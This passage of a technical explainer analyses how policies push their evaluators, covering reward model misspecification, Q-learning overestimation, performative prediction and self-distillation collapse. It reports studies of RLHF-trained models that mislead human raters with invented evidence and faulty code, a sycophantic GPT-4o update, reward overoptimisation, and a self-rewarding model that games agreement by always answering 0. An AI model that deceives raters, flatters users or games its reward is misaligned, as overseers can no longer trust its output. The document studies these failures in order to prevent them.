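At 550 words, the interval includes zero, so the pupils can keep him there by padding every other essay. By choosing a different q, they can bring him as close as they like to any value between 500 and 600 and hold him there. They can also move him up and down by padding for long enough and then stopping for long enough. His step size affects how quickly he responds, but it doesn't appear in the table.

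A set of drifts can still support a guarantee. At 600 words, none of the attainable drifts is positive, so apart from noise the pupils can't push him any higher. In general, the evaluator can't drift out of a region if every attainable drift at its edge points inward or along the edge. This guarantee is stronger than one based on a single λ(w) because it doesn't require predicting how the policy will behave, though it does require knowing everything the policy could do. If the pupils discover a third kind of essay with 900 words, the upper limit rises to 900.

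## How a policy's data comes to push in one direction

The attainable drifts cover every direction in which a policy could move its evaluator. Ordinary training often settles on one unintentionally. The policy can change which cases the evaluator learns from, pick out the evaluator's overestimates, mislead the people who supply the labels, or stop producing the data that would correct old mistakes. To find the cause in each case, it helps to ask whether the push would vanish if the data came from someone who had never seen the evaluator's scores.

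### Correct labels on a changing set of essays

Suppose the school tells the marker the correct mark for every essay, and he only has to learn how marks depend on length. The true mark is 10x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. It peaks at 25 for an essay of 500 words and then falls. If he fits a curve of this form, his pupils can't bias him by choosing which lengths to write. He will learn the same curve from any varied set of lengths, though he will learn it faster from some sets than from others.

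Suppose he can only fit a straight line. When the lengths spread evenly around an average of m hundred words, the best line has a slope of 10 − 2m. Essays of about 300 words give a line that rises 4 marks per hundred words, and essays of about 700 words give one that falls by 4. Even though every label is correct, the pupils can move his line steadily by writing longer essays. This happens because his model is *misspecified*, meaning that it can't represent the true relation exactly, so its best fit depends on where the data lie. Statisticians call it a *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the rule for labelling them doesn't.

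If the essays came from pupils who never saw his marks, the average length would stay the same, and so would his line. There would be no push, but the line would still be wrong. Fitted to essays of about 300 words, it would give a 700-word essay about 37 marks when the true mark is 21.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this problem in RLHF, where the reward model learns from the starting policy's answers. With unlimited data, the reward model reaches the best fit for those answers, but once the policy has changed, training needs the best fit for its current answers. The estimate of the reward model's parameters is therefore *inconsistent*, meaning that more data from the old policy doesn't bring it to the right values. This error also affects the direction in which training moves the policy,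 so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and time.

The argument requires the reward model to be misspecified, meaning that it can't match human judgement exactly. The paper treats this as the normal case. It also derives an upper bound on the harm from keeping the old reward model, and this bound need not shrink as data accumulate. But an upper bound can't show that there is any harm, so the argument depends on misspecification.

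One remedy is *importance weighting*, which makes old data count as if the current policy had produced them. Each labelled pair of answers gets a weight equal to the probability that the current policy would write both, divided by the same probability for the old policy. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of six. The rater's preference cancels out of the ratio because the rater would judge the same two answers the same way whichever policy wrote them. The method needs no new answers or labels, but its error guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, which tends to grow as the current policy moves further from the old one.

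In a small demonstration, the policy chose points on a plane with a bumpy true reward, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Under standard training, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate about the policy's current choices. Retraining with importance weights every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

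For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model, the *gold reward*, in place of human judgement to label the training pairs and judge the final answers. They retrained the smaller reward model after every 100,000 samples. The table shows how often the gold reward scored the policy's answer above a reference answer.

| Task and policy model | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
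|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the top row averages several runs (three, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points). When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold reward, the win rate on the summary task rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

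It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weights. Full importance weights vary greatly for long answers, so the experiments used weights raised to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014. Powers up to 30 times larger gave win rates between 70.0 and 74.3 per cent with no clear trend, compared with 64.4 per cent for standard training.

They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Standard training uses the starting model as the reference throughout, while they move the reference to the latest policy at each retraining. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6 per cent. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5, and the full method scored 68.6 with two rounds and 71.7 with three. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further in stages.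 The demonstration on the plane, which used the full weights, is cleaner evidence for the argument about misspecification.

Importance weighting doesn't stop a policy from moving its evaluator. If a few of the marker's old essays were long, weighting his data to match pupils who now write 700 words would turn his slope from +4 towards −4. His line would be more accurate for those pupils because it had shifted to fit their essays. To be accurate for both short and long essays, he needs a model that isn't limited to a straight line.

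### Picking what the critic overrates

A policy can also turn errors that average zero into a push in one direction. Suppose two turns at a junction both lead to a 20-minute trip. The taxi driver's estimate for each is 2 minutes too high or too low, independently and with equal chance, and he takes the turn that looks shorter. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 18 minutes, so the estimate he acts on averages 19 minutes.

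He then uses this optimistic figure to correct his estimate for the junction before, where he again chooses whichever turn looks best. Suppose every choice adds a minute of optimism, and minutes still count 0.9 times as much with each later junction. The excess B then settles at 9 minutes, the solution of B = 0.9(B + 1).

Researchers usually maximise rewards rather than minimise minutes, so they call this *overestimation*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that it can occur even when the errors aren't random or independent. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For the driver's estimates of 18 and 22, C is 4 and m is 2, so the minimum error is 2 minutes, which is the error he makes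 by picking 18.

Slow updating helps when the errors come from noise, because reducing the noise also reduces the overestimation. But van Hasselt and colleagues also produced overestimation without noise. They gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial for each action to exact values at a slightly different set of points. The polynomials erred between the points, and the highest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value almost everywhere. Repeating such a fit gives the same errors, so averaging the results would not remove them.

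The researchers then examined DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and already used a delayed copy of its critic to compute targets. In the six games they plotted, its value estimates ended well above the rewards its policy earned. In two of them the excess was extreme, and scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their *Double DQN* uses the current network to choose an action and the delayed copy to value it, so an error in one need not carry over to the other. This made the estimates much more accurate and raised scores in several games. However, the delayed copy is still an earlier version of the same network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial.

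Policies that improve by small steps, without an explicit search for the best action, also lead the critic to overestimate value. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved this in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* for sufficiently small steps, provided that the critic doesn't start out underestimating on average. They also measured the overestimation in Lillicrap and colleagues' method, which uses slowly averaged target networks. On two simulated walking robots, the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states clearly exceeded an estimate of the true value from 1,000 episodes.

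Double DQN's remedy barely helped because it depends on two estimates having different errors. In these systems, the policy changes so slowly that the current critic and its delayed copy are almost the same and make almost the same errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues also compared different speeds for the target network on one of the robots, a one-legged hopper. With a fixed policy, the value estimates ended up similar at every speed, though they fluctuated more without a slow target. With a policy that was learning from the critic, fast targets made the estimates diverge, and slow targets curbed the divergence. This is good evidence for slow updating. It also shows that the policy's response caused the divergence, since fast targets did little harm when the policy was fixed.

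Slow targets didn't remove the overestimation, however, which the authors had measured with such targets in place. A change to the learning rule greatly reduced it. The authors trained two critics and computed the target for both from the lower of the two estimates, so an overestimate reached the target only if both critics made it. The rule can produce underestimates instead, but the authors preferred these because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, which keeps the error from spreading.

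To stop this push, the estimate used to value a choice needs to be independent of the estimate used to make it. Collecting the data independently of the policy would not reliably stop it. The polynomials had fixed sample points, and taking the highest polynomial still produced a bias. The driver's own data may even help, because he tries the turn he has overrated and learns how long it really takes.

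Recent work has tried to stabilise training without slow copies and the delay they cause. *Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2025) cites CrossQ, which removes the target network and stabilises the critic by rescaling its internal signals. The paper's own method copies the critic, freezes the copy for a short period (20 updates in one group of robot tasks) and computes all the targets from it. The paper calls this training without a target network, though the frozen copy serves the same purpose with a short delay.

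The slow copies, called target critics, also lack a general guarantee of convergence. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional Critic Modeling for Provably Convergent Off-Policy Actor-Critic* that most successful actor-critic methods that reuse old data rely on target critics, but that no one had proved these methods converge when the critic is an approximation. They instead give the critic a description of the policy as an extra input, so it can value many policies rather than tracking the current one. They prove convergence for a linear version with known features and test a neural version on two control tasks.

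### Answers that convince the raters

In the cases so far, the labels and rewards have been correct. In RLHF, labels come from people with limited time, and a policy can change how often the same people make mistakes.

Suppose raters accept 20 per cent of wrong answers with obvious faults and 90 per cent of those with hidden faults. If a tenth of the wrong answers have hidden faults, raters accept 27 per cent of all wrong answers. Training rewards the answers they accept, so hidden faults become more common. Once half of the wrong answers have them, raters accept 55 per cent, although each rater is as careful as before. The extra mistakes all raise the policy's reward, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated acceptance rate.

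Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the RLHF-trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The study measured the rater errors that can produce this kind of push, but it did not track what happens when a reward model is retrained on them.

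A year later, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

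If raters judged only answers from a source that never trained on their approval, the share of hidden faults would not grow and the push would vanish. Raters would still accept 27 per cent of wrong answers, though, and a reward model would learn that fixed bias. Importance weighting would make matters worse here because the rater's verdict cancels out of the weight, so a wrongly approved answer counts for more as the policy becomes more likely to write it.

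Some labelling biases are easier to handle. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as a judge, it slightly favoured whichever answer came first. For the final evaluation, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. This works because the experimenter controls the order. The policy controls how convincing an answer looks, so swapping the answers round does nothing about that. (A policy that anticipated its effect on later training could exploit the weakness deliberately, but selection alone is enough to produce the push.)

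### Behaviour that drops out of the data

The driver knows two routes that both average 30 minutes. One day the first takes 50 minutes. With a step size of 0.3, his estimate for that route rises to 36, so he switches to the second route and may never go back. If the first route had instead taken 10 minutes, his estimate would have fallen to 24. He would have kept using it, and ordinary days would have brought the estimate back to 30.

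Good and bad luck are equally common here, but only the effects of good luck get corrected, so the table fills up with routes that look worse than they are. A smaller step size makes it less likely that a single bad day will put him off a route, but it can't correct an error that has already put him off one. The lower-of-two-critics rule has a related problem. The policy avoids actions whose value the rule underestimates, which keeps the underestimates from spreading, but without random exploration it also never collects the data that would correct them.

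A moving average also gives less and less weight to behaviour the policy has abandoned. In a neural network, updates for common cases can shift the outputs for rare ones, and there may be too little data on the rare cases to undo those shifts.

Sandhu and Parr (2026) explain in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* that an update is certain to improve a policy only if its estimated gain exceeds the critic's average error over the situations that the *new* policy will meet. Training controls the error only over situations that earlier policies met. The average errors over these two sets of situations can differ by as much as 2/(1 − γ) times the share of visits that has shifted. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a shift of 5 per cent could add an error of up to 10, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100. That is a worst case, but it means that a small error on recent data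 is weak evidence about behaviour the policy has dropped.

In one experiment, an agent starts at the top left of a four-room grid and has to reach the bottom right, though its moves sometimes take it in an unintended direction. It was trained with PPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. By about update 50, the critic was overestimating the value of squares along the left wall, which it had rarely seen, and the policy for that area got worse. By update 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, so the critic got little of the data it needed to correct itself. Performance collapsed at around update 80. It recovered only because the agent avoided the area, and the agent still behaved badly when a stray move took it there.

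Their alternative has the critic evaluate one fixed policy while a second policy gathers the data and continues to change. It replaces the fixed policy only when the critic's estimates have settled or a time limit has passed. In the four rooms, the agent reached the best policy after 40 replacements in 195 rounds. This is the reverse of a slow evaluator, because it gives the extra time to the critic.

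The version that waits for the estimates to settle scored higher than PPO on eleven of sixteen Atari games. Six of the gains were statistically significant at a lenient 10 per cent level, and none of the losses were. It made little difference on simulated robots. These scores don't isolate the effect of missing data, so the grid is still the most direct evidence, though it is small.

Collecting data independently of the policy would remove this push, as long as the data kept covering all the rooms, or all the routes. The driver would keep learning about a route even after a bad day on it. But he would have to spend many of his trips on routes he has good reason to avoid.

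## When the feedback loop corrects the push and when it amplifies it

When a reward model starts to score long answers higher, the policy writes longer answers, and training on these can either weaken or strengthen the reward model's preference for length. A smaller step size removes the instability if the preference weakens, but only delays it if the preference strengthens.

### A loop that corrects itself

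Let x be the length of an answer as a multiple of the ideal length, and let the answer's true quality be x − x²/2. Quality peaks at ½ when x = 1, returns to zero at x = 2 and is negative after that. The reward model can only fit a straight line with slope w, so it adds w points for each unit of length. As with the marker's straight line, the best slope depends on the answers in the data. If their lengths are spread symmetrically around a mean m, the best slope is 1 − m, which is the slope of the true curve at m.

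The policy wants a high score, but length also costs it κm²/2. It therefore maximises wm − κm²/2 and settles at m = w/κ. Once it has settled, the slope that best fits its answers is 1 − w/κ, and the reward model moves a fraction η of the way there:

w ← w + η(1 + gw − w), where g = −1/κ.

The *loop gain* g measures how far the reward model's target moves, through the policy's response, when w moves by one unit.

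With κ = 0.1, the gain g is −10 and w has a rest point at 1/(1 − g) = 1/11, or about 0.091. At that point, the policy writes answers of mean length 0.91, whose true quality is 0.496 out of a possible 0.5. Whether w converges to the rest point depends on η, because each update multiplies its distance from that point by 1 − 11η.

If developers retrain the reward model in full each time (η = 1), the multiplier is −10, so the slope overshoots its equilibrium and lands ten times as far away on the other side. Suppose the first answers have a mean length of 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.5. The policy then writes answers of length 5, and retraining on those gives a slope of −4. Lengths can't be negative, so the policy writes empty answers. Retraining on those gives a slope of 1, and the policy writes answers of length 10. From then on, it alternates between empty answers and answers ten times too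 long.

For any η below 2/11 (about 0.18), the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 and the swings die out. At η = 0.01, the distance from the rest point halves about every six updates. Slow updating stops the swings in this case because the policy shortens its answers before the reward model has overcorrected for the long ones.

The loop also reduces the effect of pushes from other sources. If one of them adds a constant b to the target, the rest point moves by b/(1 − g), which is b/11. Without the policy's response, it would move by b.

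### A loop that feeds itself

Now let the labels come from raters who give length more credit as answers get longer, perhaps because they can't check everything in a long answer and take its length as a sign of care. This adds km to the best slope, which becomes 1 − m + km, and the gain becomes (k − 1)/κ. With κ = 0.1 and k = 1.12, g is 1.2 and the rule is

w ← w + η(1 + 0.2w).

The bracket is positive whenever w is above −5, so w rises at every update, however small η is. w still has a rest point at −5, but it now moves away from that point. Each update multiplies the distance, w + 5, by 1 + 0.2η, so the distance doubles in about 347 updates at η = 0.01 and about 3,466 at η = 0.001.

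Well before that, the mean length passes 2 and the average answer is worth no more than an empty one. If w starts at 0.091, where the first loop settled, this takes about 11 updates at η = 0.01 and about 106 at η = 0.001.

Other values of k show where the behaviour changes, still with κ = 0.1:

| Raters' extra credit, k | Loop gain, g | Step sizes that settle | Settled length | True quality there |
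|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | below 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −5 | below 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | any up to 1 | 10 | −40 |
| 1.09 | 0.9 | any up to 1 | 100 | −4,900 |
| 1.12 | 1.2 | none | none | – |

The loop doesn't settle at any step size if the gain g is above 1, and settles only at small step sizes if g is below −1. Between those values it settles even under full retraining, but it can settle on a bad reward model. At k = 1, the raters' extra credit exactly cancels the true penalty for long answers, and the reward model converges in a single retraining to a slope that makes answers ten times too long. As the gain approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − g) also magnifies any outside push, tenfold at a gain of 0.9.

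The marker whose pupils always wrote 20 words more than his current normal had a gain of exactly 1, because his target rose one word for every word his normal rose. When the pupils reached their limit, the gain dropped to zero and he settled. Most real loops have such a limit, so a gain measured early in training may not hold later. An evaluator with many parameters also has different gains in different directions, and a gain above 1 in a single direction is enough for it to run away.

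### Critics that chase their own estimates

A critic can form such a loop without any policy adapting to it, because it trains towards its own estimates. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a two-state example in chapter 11 of their textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning*. The critic has one parameter, w, and values the first state at w and the second at 2w. Moving from the first to the second earns no reward, so the target for the first state is the discounted value of the second, 2γw. The update is

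w ← w + η(2γw − w).

The target moves by 2γ when w moves by one, so w grows whenever γ is above ½. In his lecture slides, Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison starts with w = 10, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. The target is 19.8, so the first update raises w to 10.98. This also raises the second state's value from 20 to 21.96, so the target is still 1.98 times w. The value of w doubles in about 7 updates at η = 0.1, 71 at η = 0.01 and 708 at η = 0.001.

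Data from the second state would stop the growth. If the episode ends there with no reward, each update for that state lowers w by 4ηw, while each update for the first state raises it by 0.98ηw. The estimates then shrink as long as at least a fifth of the updates are for the second state. In *off-policy* learning, where the critic learns about one policy from another policy's data, the updates for the second state can be missing.

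A target network doesn't change the threshold. If the slow copy has parameter w′ and step size τ, the critic settles at 2γw′ and the copy updates as w′ ← w′ + τ(2γ − 1)w′. So w′ still grows whenever γ is above ½, at a speed set by τ.

The same chapter presents a larger example that Leemon Baird devised in 1995. It has seven states, and the critic gives each a value by adding up some of eight parameters. The data cover all seven states equally, but the critic is learning about a policy that always goes to the seventh. From the usual starting values, the parameters grow without limit at any positive step size. Misspecification can't be the cause, because every reward is zero and the critic would be exactly right if all its parameters were zero.

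The growth continues even when every update averages over all seven states, which removes the noise, so noise isn't the cause either. Lowering η only slows the growth. With γ = 0.99, the fastest-growing part of the estimates in that version doubles about every 290 updates at η = 0.01 and every 2,900 at η = 0.001. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) notes that gradient TD methods, which use a different update rule, remove the divergence but converge very slowly on this example.

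### Retraining on data that respond to the model

The most general published threshold comes from work on *performative* predictions, which change the outcomes they are about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They analyse what happens when the bank repeatedly refits its model in full to the data that its last model produced. Their condition for convergence uses three constants:

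- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the items in one dataset to turn it into the other.
- The *smoothness* β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. If β is large, a small change in the data can pull hard on the parameters.
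- The *strong convexity* γ (here not a discount factor) is the least curvature the loss can have. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so the same pull moves the best fit less.

Moving the parameters by one unit thus moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ and the best fit by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, which means ε < γ/β, each retraining brings the model closer to a single *stable point*, where retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that for any β and γ, if ε is γ/β or more, there are some problems on which full retraining never settles.

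The quantity εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain and doesn't show whether the gain is positive or negative. If we treat the best slope in the length example as the data point and half the squared error as the loss, then β and γ are both 1, and ε is 10 for the first loop and 1.2 for the second. Both loops fail the condition, but small steps can stabilize only the first, which fails by more. Therefore, a developer who knows only that the condition fails can't tell whether slower updates would help. That depends on whether the model's influence moves its target back towards the rest point or further away.

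Slow updates would fix the problem in one of the paper's own examples. The outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so a model that is fully retrained each time alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A model that moved only a small fraction of the way toward each new outcome would hover around ½, which is the best available prediction.

The paper has a separate theorem for small gradient steps. The number of steps required grows roughly in proportion to 1/η, while the limit on the sensitivity ε changes only a little. With β = γ = 1, that limit rises from 0.2 at the largest allowed step size to 0.5 as η approaches zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates them may still settle, as the first length example does. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of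 the three assumptions fails. Strong convexity usually fails for neural networks, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

A stable point need not be the best one either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the prediction, the stable model has parameter μ/(1 − ε) and the most accurate one has μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, although 0.33 would predict better.

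Two later papers change the data instead of the step size. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, which multiplies the limit on the gain by 1 − α. If more than a sixth of the reward model's training signal were independent in this way, the gain of 1.2 in the length example would fall below 1, though the length could still settle at an enormous value.

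*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on a mixture of datasets from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. The older data restrain each overreaction, as a small step size does. But no fixed mixture can stop a gain of 1.2 from amplifying errors. The weights in the mixture add up to 1, so an error common to all the old datasets still comes back 1.2 times as large.

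### Teachers with no outside label

The bank at least finds out who repays. Some training methods have no such outside check, because the student learns from the answers of a teacher that is an average of past students. If the student always ends up the same small distance beyond the teacher, the gain is 1, as it was for the marker.

Voting can raise the gain further. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the teacher gives the right one with probability p, and the label is the majority answer from three attempts. The label is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.648 when p is 0.6 and 0.352 when p is 0.4. If the student learns to give each answer as often as the vote picks it, and the teacher slowly follows the student, the gain near p = ½ is 1.5. A teacher that starts slightly above ½ therefore ends up always right, and one that starts slightly below ends up always wrong. The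 distance from ½ initially doubles in about 139 updates at η = 0.01 and about 1,387 at η = 0.001.

Such a loop can also amplify noise. Shenfeld and colleagues report that when the student served as its own teacher, small random fluctuations in the student's word probabilities grew rapidly until training diverged. An averaged teacher picks up less of this noise, so any error that grows starts out smaller. In their experiments, this was enough to keep training stable, and the averaged teacher also gave better results than a frozen one.

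#### Image classifiers that keep adapting

Image-recognition researchers ran into the long-run problem some years ago. In *test-time adaptation*, a classifier keeps training after deployment on the unlabelled images it has to classify. One method, CoTTA, takes its training labels from a teacher model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the classifier's.

*RDumb* (2023) tested adaptation methods on very long streams of corrupted photographs and found that they improved at first and then collapsed. It proposed regularly resetting the classifier to its original state. In one test, another method, EATA, which instead adds a penalty meant to prevent collapse, fell almost to chance accuracy when its filter let through the most uncertain predictions. The version with resets did not collapse at the same setting. Resetting does fairly little harm in these tests because the classifier adapts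 again quickly.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that CoTTA was the only method in that comparison with an averaged teacher. It finds the long-run failure in several newer methods with averaged teachers, although in theory the slow teacher should have prevented it.

Resets interrupt the growth without changing the gain. In the length example with a gain of 1.2, resetting the slope to its starting value every 100 updates keeps the mean length just below 2 at η = 0.001. At η = 0.01, the mean length reaches about 12 before each reset. A small step size therefore helps more when the developer also resets, because it only has to delay the growth until the next reset.

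Resetting at fixed intervals has its own drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows accuracy dropping sharply after every reset, and argues that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that regular resets come too early or too late when the images don't change on a regular schedule. Its method resets only when it detects a high risk of collapse. It starts with the layers nearest the output and includes more layers as the estimated damage increases.

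#### Language models that label their own answers

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a slow teacher to train a student on mathematical reasoning without access to correct answers. In the version relevant here, the teacher answers each question eight times, its most common answer becomes the label, and the student is rewarded for matching it. The teacher is a moving average of the student, with a step size that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 during training.

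In three comparison methods, the current model supplied its own reward, and all three collapsed on both plotted datasets. A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In one example it correctly worked out the fraction 109/33, whose numerator and denominator add up to 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The method with the slow teacher didn't collapse, and its labels became more accurate as training went on. With a frozen teacher, label accuracy stayed nearly flat. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 per cent on a set of school-level word problems with the slow teacher and 88.4 per cent with the frozen one.

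When the current model labels its own answers, it can earn full reward by answering 0 to every question, because all its attempts agree. With a slow teacher, answering 0 earns nothing until the teacher's majority answer is also 0. The slow teacher therefore protects better against sudden tricks than against errors it already makes.

The runs lasted between 100 and 330 steps. With that schedule, a constant push would take the teacher about 40 per cent of the way to its destination in the shortest runs and about 80 per cent in the longest, so the teacher could move far enough to go wrong. But by the end, its step size was so small that it had almost stopped. The teacher prevented collapse during these runs, in models whose majority answers were often right to begin with. The results can't show what a teacher that kept moving would do over thousands of steps.

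#### Longer runs with some outside help

Researchers have tested slow teachers for longer in self-distillation, though with some outside information. Hübotter and colleagues give the teacher one of the student's successful answers, which they identify using an answer key.

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two teachers for training Qwen3-8B this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions. One is an averaged teacher (η = 0.04), and the other copies the student every 50 steps and stays frozen in between. Both lag the student by the same amount on average. After 100 steps, 75.5 per cent of test answers were correct with the copying teacher and 71.3 per cent with the averaged one.

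Over 300 steps, the order reversed. The student with the copying teacher collapsed to zero in all three runs on chemistry, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three on biology. In the chemistry run examined, the teacher had copied the student at step 150, when the student was unusually erratic. The student with the averaged teacher did not collapse, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 79.8 per cent to 71.3 per cent at the end. The *entropy* of its word choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are, rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 and was still rising when the run stopped. A student whose teacher was frozen from the start did slightly better, at 72.5 per cent. Averaging therefore prevented a collapse within 300 steps but not a steady drift, and it is unknown whether that drift would have ended in collapse.

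The best results came from a teacher that copies the student only when the student shows progress. At least 30 steps must have passed, the student's average reward must have risen by 0.05 since the last copy, and its longest answers must not be too long compared with the average. This teacher copied the student three times, at steps 45, 85 and 130, and the student finished at 80.6 per cent. Without the reward condition, training collapsed at step 218. That condition relies on the answer key, which provides evidence from outside the teacher and student.

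Kim and colleagues saw the loop both correct and amplify the push in the same method. With a frozen teacher, the student's answers to mathematics problems first became much shorter and then lengthened slightly. They attribute the recovery to the teacher becoming less confident because the shorter answers gave it less help. This loop is corrective but weak. With the averaged teacher, as described earlier, the shortening seemed to reinforce itself.

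The way a teacher moves can matter as much as its average speed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared several teachers for training a model on mathematics. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 67.4 before training, 71.9 with a frozen teacher and 65.3 with an averaged teacher at η = 0.05. When the teacher instead moved 40 per cent of the way to the student every ten steps, which covers about the same distance, the score was 71.8. They attribute the averaged teacher's low score to its step-to-step fluctuations, which the student copies at every word. If they are right, slower or less frequent updates can prevent part of the damage from fast averaging.

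The same researchers also trained models on four subjects in turn: mathematics, science, software tool use, and programming. The scores of the student with the averaged teacher collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. With a frozen teacher, the student's score in mathematics still fell from 56.4 per cent to 34.4 by the end, and its score in tool use fell to 9.9. A third model had no teacher and trained directly on rewards for its answers. It learned mathematics and science less well at first, but finished above its starting point in every category tested.

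## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

The slowest possible reward model is a frozen one. Its step size is zero, so the policy's data can't change it and there is no feedback loop. But the policy keeps learning from the reward model's scores, and the longer it does so, the more it exploits the reward model's mistakes.

### The price of standing still

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect with a gold reward model in place of human judgement. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, froze these smaller models, and trained policies to score well on them. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the gold model first rose and then fell.

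Gao and colleagues measured the distance by the *KL divergence* between the current policy and the initial one. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its initial probability, averaged over the answers the policy now writes. If every answer the policy writes has become twice as likely, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. They use its square root, d, because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. For example, if answer lengths follow a bell curve and the curve shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2, so d is proportional to the shift.

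For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that can depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A policy that has gone half that far already has 85 per cent of the best possible gain. One that has gone twice as far keeps only 61 per cent, and at 2.7 times the distance the whole gain is gone.

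The reward model is the same at every point on this curve. It scores answers fairly well when they resemble the initial policy's, but it overrates some that differ more, and training moves the policy towards those. A KL penalty, which subtracts points for moving away from the initial policy, can stop this movement earlier. But in these experiments it did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance.

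Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that these methods produce the same curve and that the same formula fits it, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of learned rewards, did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

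A 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and others, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provides similar evidence from real human preferences. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

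Slow updating therefore trades one problem for another. Suppose the pupils' essays get one word longer with each essay, and the marker's idea of a normal length is a moving average. After 100 essays, his position depends on his step size as follows:

| Step size | Rise in the marker's normal | Gap between the latest essay and his normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0 words | 100 words |
| 0.001 | 5 words | 95 words |
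| 0.01 | 37 words | 63 words |
| 0.1 | 91 words | 9 words |

Each row adds up to 100 because the gap is whatever part of the pupils' movement he doesn't follow. The gap lets the pupils exploit his ignorance of long essays, while following them lets them influence his standard. Which is worse depends on the labels. If the labels are correct, following the pupils teaches him about the essays he now has to mark.

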